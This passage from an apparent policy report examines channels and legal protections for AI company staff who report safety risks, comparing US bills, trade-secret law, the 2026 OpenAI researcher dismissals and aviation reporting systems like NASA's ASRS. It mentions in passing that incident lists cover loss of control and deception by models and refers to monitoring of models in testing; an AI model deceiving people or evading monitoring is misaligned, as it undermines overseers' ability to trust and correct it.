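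Beri and Baker think their reliance on famous cases explains why only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story. The same bias may well inflate the figure for retaliation, because a dramatic dismissal also makes a better story. The sample has 30 cases, 73% of them American and none from a modern AI company, so small differences between percentages mean little. The results are most useful where other studies agree, as they do on the importance of moral motives.

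#### The ten recommendations

From the cases and earlier research, Beri and Baker derived ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction that results from their report.
2. Set sanctions high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Forbid employers to retaliate, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence.
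5. Let people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
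10. Consider adding a unit that advises people before they report.

The evidence for these recommendations is uneven. The cases directly support protection from retaliation, and they lend some support to the advice on staffing and trust, because many people had doubted that anyone would act. The evidence for rewards comes mainly from other research and the SEC's record, since only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. The advice on publicity is based on the slow start of the SEC and CFTC programmes, which Beri and Baker attribute only tentatively to low awareness.

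Beri and Baker studied how an office can attract reports and deliberately did not address how it should process them. They therefore say little about how officials would test a technical claim or respond to an urgent one.

It also depends on somebody else writing the rules, because the reward is a share of a sanction and a company can be sanctioned only if it has broken a law. An employee who reports a danger that no law covers would earn nothing, and an office set up to uncover non-compliance might drop the case. The model is well suited to chip smuggling, where the rules are clear and the culprits are hiding, but much less suited to a company that runs a poor safety test and describes it in carefully accurate language.

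Beri and Baker also caution against starting with very high sanctions and rewards, because companies could use a generous programme as an argument against audits. They suggest lawmakers might do better to begin with a few laws and extend the programme gradually.

### Investigating regulators in three federal bills

Congress is considering rules that such an office could enforce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess a company's models or safety practices.

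| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a company needs before releasing a model |
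| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

#### Whether staff would have a channel

These regulators would learn about dangers chiefly from companies and evaluators. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), listed safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from developers among the SAFE AI Act's main elements. It did not mention a channel for staff, and Hashim and colleagues describe none in any of the three bills. A summary can omit minor provisions, so this is weaker evidence than the bills' text, but it suggests that none of the sponsors has made insider risk reports central to the design.

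The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, comes close to creating a channel for staff reports. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and registrations, and would license the verification organisations. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the Under Secretary to create a secure method for submitting the verifiers' reports and other sensitive information, and a process that protects trade secrets, both of which a channel for staff would need.

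The incident reports would miss much of what staff know. The July bill's list of critical safety incidents covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control and some deception by models. Like SB 53's list, it leaves out badly run safety tests. A company that quietly shortened a test might be breaking its own safety framework. The bill would require large developers to follow their frameworks, and an outside auditor would check compliance once a year, but an auditor who did not know what to look for could easily miss the change.

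Government evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, could become an informal channel for risk reports. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, though his own bill relies on verification organisations. An employee could tell an evaluator which test to look at, and the evaluator could look at it the same week, which no hotline could match. But colleagues may notice who talks to the evaluator, and a conversation in a company's office is not a confidential report unless the law makes it one. Evaluators would need a private way to hear from staff and a rule about what they may repeat.

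The SAFE AI Act's timetable strengthens the case for a reporting channel. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would lack much of the new system for identifying one. Reports from company staff could fill part of that gap.

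#### Protection and reception in separate bills

Whistleblower provisions can also disappear as a bill develops. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes an earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, whose whistleblower section covered the whole AI industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* praised it for giving staff rights they could not sign away and for having no expiry date, and compared the July FRONTIER Act unfavourably with it.

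The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a separate bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think it already meets most of the requirements for good legislation, but they suggest amendments in five areas, including reporting channels. Congress could pass this bill or create a regulator without doing both, but a regulator alone would depend on people who might lose their jobs for talking to it.

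Frazier's hotline would give the tester in the hypothetical case much the same help as Third Opinion. Beri and Baker's office might find that the company broke no law, in which case there would be no sanction from which to pay a reward. The regulator in the SAFE AI Act looks most useful, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before a release. They could run the full number of attempts and find out what the tester does not know. But they would have to learn that the company had shortened its own test, and the tester would still need a safe way to tell them.

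### A new body or a desk at an existing agency

Lawmakers could create a separate organisation for insider risk reports or add a small team to an existing agency. Bullock and Arnold's phrase "hotline or office" allows for both. Beri and Baker want an office devoted to AI, but the SEC and CFTC programmes they take as models are parts of larger regulators.

A reporting desk inside an existing agency could open quickly and with few staff, as the EU AI Office's did. The agency would already have lawyers, secure systems and working relations with other authorities. If it also receives the companies' own reports, its staff can compare them with what employees say about the same danger. California makes this comparison harder by sending the two kinds of report to different agencies.

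In the United States, one candidate is CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have directed companies' incident reports to it, and the SAFE AI Act would give it power over the pace of AI development. CAISSI's staff would already understand the tests that insiders are likely to report on.

A new agency might also be weak in practice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes that criticism of the July bill in its title, although the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend even a company's internal use of a model. A receiving body with few staff could be worse than none, because people would take risks to report to it and then be left waiting for an answer.

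The argument for a new body is strongest where an agency's existing work conflicts with hearing from insiders. The SEC's focus on investors is one example. A testing centre has a subtler conflict. If it has found a model acceptable and an employee then reports that the company gave it a weaker version to test, the report also casts doubt on the centre's own result. Officials might be slow to reopen the case, and company staff might expect this.

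The need for specialisation may also favour a separate body. Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower law succeeds when lawmakers tailor it to a particular industry, and the same could be true of the body that receives reports. A separate body would keep experts whom a desk inside a large agency might lose to more urgent work. But it would have to find enough for them to do, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models and it might receive few serious reports a year.

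The better choice depends on whether the body is meant to investigate or advise. An investigator needs legal powers, access to models and the company's own reports, and a protected desk inside a regulator is probably the quicker and cheaper way to get them. A small separate organisation would be better for advice, because advisers should be independent of anyone who can open a case. Reports about the regulator's own mistakes should go to someone else, such as an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within but does not answer to the managers under investigation. Congress could add the desk to any of the three bills with a short amendment that names the recipient, sets deadlines for replies and allows contractors and outside testers to use the desk.

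## What staff may lawfully tell the body, and their protection from retaliation

If an insider reports a risk in the United States, the company can sue them for disclosing its secrets, and it can dismiss or otherwise punish them. Different laws cover such lawsuits and retaliation, but under both the outcome can depend on who received the report.

### Trade-secret immunity

Since 2016 a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. A person who sues their employer for retaliating against such a report may use the secret in court if they file it under seal.

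The immunity has limits even when the worker discloses to an eligible recipient. It applies to trade-secret law, so it doesn't clearly prevent a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't stop a company from firing the worker. The worker may also have to prove that they meet the conditions. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or whether the employee had any other use for them.

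A nonprofit receiving body is neither a government official nor a lawyer. A worker who sent it test records could argue that it was only a go-between, since the statute covers disclosures to an official "directly or indirectly". That argument would be weak if the nonprofit never passed the records on. The nonprofit could have lawyers take its reports, though the other conditions would still apply. Lawmakers could also name it as an authorised recipient. Britain's list of prescribed persons already includes a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, for reports about child welfare.

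Workers who disclose a trade secret to report a danger have no immunity unless they suspect a violation of law, even if they report it confidentially to a federal official. However, not all confidential information is a trade secret. A trade secret must have economic value because competitors don't know it, so the mere fact that a company shortened a test may not qualify, while the test questions or the model's design might. If the receiving body can demand documents, the worker can tell it which ones to request instead of taking them.

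### *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres, fired vice president Paul Somers after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law that forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Somers had not done so. The court therefore did not need to decide whether his report was true.

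An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, does protect such internal reports. But employees must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers had missed that deadline. Dodd-Frank would have given him years to sue and twice his lost pay.

As Beri and Baker's cases showed, staff often warn a manager before they report outside the company. A law written like Dodd-Frank would not protect them until they reported to the named agency, so an employer could fire them before then. A statute that creates a receiving body for AI should therefore name that body as a protected recipient and protect any earlier warning to a manager about the same danger.

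### Tests for what a worker may report

Laws also differ in what a report must be about. The table sets out the main tests.

| Test | Where it applies | What the report must concern |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of law | Trade-secret immunity, most state whistleblower laws, and federal laws for particular industries | Something the law already forbids |
| Substantial and specific danger | Federal employees; New York's general whistleblower law | A serious and identifiable danger, lawful or not |
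| Catastrophic risk | California's SB 53, for covered employees | Danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| AI violation or AI security vulnerability | The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse |

The tests can produce different results for the same model. A model that a worker believes could help someone kill thirty people probably poses a substantial danger, but it falls below SB 53's threshold. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

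Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have spent decades interpreting "substantial and specific" danger in federal employees' cases and have not required a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), for example, the chief of the US Park Police had told a newspaper that a busy road often had two officers on patrol when the recommended number was four, and that accidents had increased. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The chief eventually got her job back. The case suggests that cutting a safety measure can count as such a danger, at least when there is some sign that the cut is doing harm.

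### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would apply a version of this test to private AI companies. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

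Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that a worker would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, which no comparable statute requires, and that an employer could cite almost any response, even a cosmetic one, in its defence. The burden may be somewhat lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects a worker who is reasonably mistaken about the response. Timing looks like the harder problem, because an employee who takes a new danger straight to an agency may struggle to claim that the company failed to respond to something its managers hadn't yet heard about.

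The bill also does not cover breaches of state law, although states have written most of the rules on AI safety. A Californian who reported that a developer had broken its safety framework would also need to show a federal violation or a danger. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would go further and cover any failure to follow a company's internal safety procedures. She gives the rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. Bullock and Arnold's warning that such a rule rewards weak policies has less force here, because the bill would also keep its danger test.

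#### Who could receive a report under the bill

S. 1792 protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and members or committees of Congress. It also protects reports within the company to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It does not list nonprofits or journalists as recipients.

Some government bodies might not be on the list either. CAISI tests models, and unless Congress gives it regulatory powers, a company could argue that CAISI is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. After *Digital Realty*, a worker should not count on a court to read the list broadly. The bill also doesn't say whether an agency has to be American, so a report to the EU AI Office may or may not count.

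The bill also leaves a gap around trade secrets. It protects a "lawful act" of giving information, and no contract can waive the rights it creates, but it grants no trade-secret immunity of its own. If a worker discloses a secret to report a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore doesn't apply. Congress could close this gap by extending the 2016 immunity to every disclosure the bill protects.

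#### Current status

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but neither version was law when they wrote in August. If S. 1792 does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

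### Reasonable belief and routine reports

S. 1792 and SB 53 both protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for their belief. Generally, the person must sincerely hold the belief, and someone with the same training and information must be able to reach the same conclusion. Luskin describes the standard in S. 1792 as good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, so sincerity alone would not be enough.

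Whether a report is a protected disclosure depends on what the worker knew when they made it. It can still qualify if a regulator later reruns a test and finds nothing. A receiving body can help by recording at the outset what the worker saw, what they inferred and what they didn't know.

Reporting dangers is part of safety staff's job, so an employer may also argue that a warning was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. California's general whistleblower statute rules this argument out by protecting a report whether or not making it was part of the employee's job. S. 1792 doesn't address the point. It makes no exception for routine reports to a supervisor, which favours the worker, but explicit protection would be safer.

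The tester in the invented case would have trouble meeting most of these legal tests. Like the police chief, the tester can say that managers cut a safety measure in half. But the chief could also point to a rise in accidents, while the tester doesn't know what the full test would have found. If an earlier, weaker model had completed the dangerous task even once, the tester could much more easily defend the belief that the new one could too. Under S. 1792, the company would probably argue that a shortened test was an appropriate response. The tester would have immunity for giving the test records to an official only if they suspected a violation, such as a breach of the company's safety framework.

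### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

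OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats that gave more detail. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

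The three replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article about a less easily monitored model design. Their individual accounts differ:

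- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
- Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models open to monitoring. The letter says that he understood senior people at OpenAI to support this, and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
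- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been allowed to use the account for recruiting and had asked for her access to be removed, but the IT department had not done it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Balesni also says he was told that he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations (quoted in Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The article is hardly neutral, since Koch runs AIWI and he and his two co-authors wrote it to criticise OpenAI.

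In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies.

#### What remains disputed

The public accounts do not settle what the researchers shared, whether it was confidential, or whether company rules forbade sharing it at the time. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside. Balesni acknowledges sharing materials, but he and the company may honestly disagree about what counts as "sensitive". OpenAI's motive is also in dispute. The company could have had a genuine information-security complaint but been more willing to act on it because the three worked closely with outsiders.

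The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

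#### What the law would say

Whistleblower law would probably not protect the researchers even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), explained that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but he added that this didn't make the dismissals right. S. 1792 would change little, because METR and Redwood Research are not on its list of recipients. The bill would, however, protect internal reports like the warning the two employees reportedly gave to executives.

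Bullock's view has a practical basis. Any group can call itself a safety organisation, and a company has good reason to control who sees its model designs. But safety staff need to consult people outside the company, and the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. But a company can change or reinterpret such rules, as the researchers believe OpenAI did. If the law named a receiving body, staff would have at least one outside recipient they could safely tell, and the body's duty of secrecy would address much of the company's concern about disclosure. An embedded evaluator's contract could make similar arrangements, but only for that evaluator.

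### Remedies, shares and visas

A worker who won a retaliation claim under S. 1792 would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For many AI company staff, the value of the award depends on whether "pay" includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Double pay for one lost year would be about $1.1 million if a court counted the equity, and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it didn't. Courts have not settled how to treat shares an employee has not yet earned, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity.

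Retaliation can force workers on visas to leave the country. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship, and the government generally gives them up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. S. 1792 would make them wait up to 180 days for the Labor Department before they could go to court. Gitau and colleagues propose that the government grant work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, once the worker credibly shows that retaliation has put their status at risk. The worker would not have to win the case first. Without such protection, a foreign researcher could have to leave the country before their claim succeeds.

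The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so an outside tester employed by METR would have protection against METR but probably not against the developer whose model they tested. The developer could end the tester's access without dismissing anyone. Gitau and colleagues propose extending protection to people who have access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

SEC Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede someone from contacting the SEC, including through a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act even if the agreement did not stop anyone from reporting. S. 1792 would make such an agreement unenforceable against a protected disclosure, but that would help only people who know about it. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban like the SEC's for AI companies, with fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation.

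### Who should judge a retaliation claim

Under S. 1792, the Labor Department would make the first decision on a retaliation complaint, using the procedures for airline whistleblowers. The worker would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer would lose unless it proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This standard matters when a company says it dismissed someone over information security, as OpenAI did. If the OpenAI researchers had reported to a protected recipient, and that report had contributed to their dismissal, the company would have needed strong evidence that it would have dismissed them regardless.

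The airline procedures also require a worker to complain within 90 days of the retaliation, and S. 1792 sets no other deadline for going to the Labor Department. The bill's longer limit of up to six years applies to the later court case. A court could well decide that a worker who missed the 90-day deadline had also lost the right to sue, much as Somers lost his claim under Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress should write a longer deadline for Labor Department complaints into the bill.

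The receiving body has some advantages in judging retaliation claims. It knows what the worker reported and when, and its experts could tell whether a company's sudden complaint about a tester's technical work was plausible. But it would be ruling on the honesty of its own source, and an accused company would have little reason to trust the result. A fair hearing would also require it to show the company evidence from files it had promised to keep secret. Even the Dutch agency, which investigates retaliation, does not rule on it.

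A separate authority should therefore decide the claim. With the worker's consent, the receiving body could confirm the date and subject of the report and supply technical evidence. Consent is important because a claim reveals to the employer who made the report. A worker usually has to prove that the employer knew or suspected they had reported, which is harder the better the receiving body has kept their name secret. Gitau and colleagues would presume retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report. That would help, but the employer could still say it did not know who made the report.

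## Protecting the reporter's identity: the aviation example

Workers seldom need to bring a retaliation claim if their employer never learns that they made a report. US aviation has hidden reporters' names since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use the system to report hazards and mistakes, including their own breaches of the rules. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the system's terms, there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

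### TWA Flight 514 and the move to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, the United pilots reported the incident to their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its own pilots. United had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

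The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. However, the reports went to the FAA itself, which promised to protect a reporter's name only on written request and only as far as the law allowed.

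The FAA had learned from an earlier scheme for reporting near collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on anonymity. It soon recognised that crews would not trust a programme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. In August 1975 it signed an agreement with NASA, which does research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA began taking reports the following April and received 1,464 in the first quarter of operation (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*).

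### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot takes a wrong turn on the ground at a large airport because rain has made a painted marking hard to see. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's circular describe what happens next:

1. The pilot fills in a form, usually online. An identity strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is and whether it needs detailed analysis.
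3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it. In this case that would be the airport.
4. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify something, and adds the answers to the record.
5. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it to the pilot. It keeps no copy.
6. Analysts de-identify the rest of the report and combine it with any other reports of the same event.
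7. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

The report is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip. After that, a thief or a court cannot get the pilot's name from NASA's files. The pilot still has a dated receipt to prove that they reported.

De-identifying a report takes more than deleting a name, because an aircraft type, a runway and unusual weather could together point to a single flight. Only someone who knows the work is likely to notice this. NASA (2021) says that experts handle reports case by case, trying to protect the reporter and third parties without losing the safety lesson. Many reports never reach the public database. According to Connell in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, crews and others sent in about 34,000 reports in 1998, and the database gained about 8,400 incidents, some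 of which combined several reports.

A government body also has to protect its files from public records requests. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 document justifying the collection of these reports, relies on two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, one of them for personal privacy. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 FAA order that extends similar protection to safety information from industry groups but excludes possible crimes, intentional falsification and reckless conduct.

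### Limited immunity

The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish anyone, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act if it learns of the same violation in another way, for example from radar records. In that case it may find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
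- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot lacked the necessary skill or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver because of a finding that the pilot's conduct was not "inadvertent", even though it was not deliberate either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, upheld the finding.

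ASRS's promise of confidentiality also excludes reports of accidents and crimes. NASA advises people not to submit them, because it forwards them to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached. A receiving body for AI should not copy this rule. If it did, someone who reported that a model had caused serious harm, or that managers had lied to a regulator, would lose protection because the matter was grave.

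The waiver also addresses a fear that few AI company staff have. Pilots need a licence from the FAA, so a promise of leniency from the FAA is worth a lot to them. AI researchers need no such licence, but their employer can dismiss them or withhold their shares. NASA runs a sister system for railways, under agreements between the railway companies and their regulator. NASA's joint description of the two systems includes protection from "employment action", which presumably comes from the railway agreements, because the FAA's circular does not offer it.

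### How much people report and what has changed

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, and in 2025 NASA expected about 126,000 a year. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary newsletter, put the usual intake at more than 10,000 a month and the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report at the volume NASA expected in 2025.

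NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. During the first quarter of operation it sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and 70 of those led to some action. More recent alerts have had modest results. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that crews could miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and promised to correct them.

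NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to some much larger changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other's decisions, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight. But NASA is assessing a system it runs, and other research contributed to both changes. The newsletter itself says that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

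### Why the number of reports does not measure a hazard

People choose whether to report to ASRS, so the number of reports depends on habits, forms and incentives as well as on danger. Cabin crew reports in the database rose from 61 in 1997 to 388 in 1998, after NASA gave them a form of their own. Reports from air traffic controllers also rose sharply without a sudden increase in danger. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that ASRS took in 25,293 controller reports from 2001 to 2011, and that 68% of them arrived after late 2009 through a new FAA programme for controllers.

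Serious hazards can also produce few reports. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) compared what people had reported before the accident with what instruments had recorded. The first row below gives her yearly average, and the other rows give her monthly figures multiplied by twelve.

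| Source of data on the area around the airport | What it counted | Approximate number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting systems, including ASRS | Reported close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | 18 |
| Flight tracking | Aeroplanes and helicopters within 500 feet of each other | 67 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance equipment | Instructions to the crew to avoid another aircraft | 180 |
| FAA risk-detection system | Aeroplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 4,680 |

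The rows use different definitions, so dividing one by another does not give a reporting rate. But anyone relying on the reports alone would have thought close encounters were much rarer than they were. The Army's own safety system had no record of near misses there.

The few reports did describe the right problems, such as helicopters flying above their recommended altitudes and poor communication with air traffic control. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and did not act on it promptly. Some of the hazards remained almost two years after the crash, according to Daleo's *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (2026). Protecting reporters for fifty years has not guaranteed that the FAA will act on their reports.

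A receiving body for AI would have the same difficulty interpreting the number of reports. It could not tell from three reports of shortened safety tests in a year whether the practice was rare or universal, and it should not conclude from a year without any that every company runs its tests in full.

### Review by the airline, the union and the regulator

Most reports now reach ASRS through the reporters' employers. NASA expected 126,000 reports in 2025, with airlines forwarding about 107,100 of them (85%) from their own reporting systems. Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. A committee with one member from each party reads the reports and agrees on a response, such as extra training for the pilot or a change in the airline's procedures.

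ASAP hides much less from the employer than ASRS does, so reporters depend on promises about how the airline and the FAA will use their reports. The FAA has assured participants that it will take no legal enforcement action against them (AIN, *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs*, 2023). Since 2003, it has also protected ASAP information from public disclosure (FAA, *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)*, 2003).

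When reports go to the airline, people who know it can fix a problem directly, but the airline may prefer not to hear about the problem or not to share it. The NASA paper *ASRS* notes that companies may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad, and that fear of legal liability can distort their investigations even when reporters have some immunity. If an airline keeps its reports to itself, other airlines learn nothing from them, as happened with United's warning in 1974.

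Numbers from these programmes are also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs an ASAP for smaller operators, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation thought that safer flying, the season and lower participation could all have contributed.

An AI company could set up a committee like this with a regulator and a representative of its staff. It would suit mistakes that the company wants to correct, such as when an engineer accidentally removes a safeguard. But most AI company staff have no union, and a representative chosen by managers would reassure few people. The tester in the invented case would be reporting a decision by managers, so the committee would be telling the managers about a complaint against them.

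### Britain's charity

The United Kingdom has had its own confidential aviation reporting system, CHIRP, since 1982. An independent charity runs it, and the aviation regulator provides much of the funding. CHIRP follows up individual cases more closely than ASRS does. Its staff talk to the reporter, agree on what they may reveal, and can then raise the matter with the employer or regulator without giving the reporter's name. They generally do not act on anonymous reports because they cannot validate them.

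CHIRP is the more useful model for handling a single serious concern about one AI company. ASRS can remove a reporter's name quickly because its analysts seldom have to argue with a company about one report. CHIRP has to keep the name until discussion of the report ends, so its reporters have to trust a small staff. As a charity, CHIRP can ask a company for answers but can't compel it to give them.

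### Boeing and the limits of learning systems

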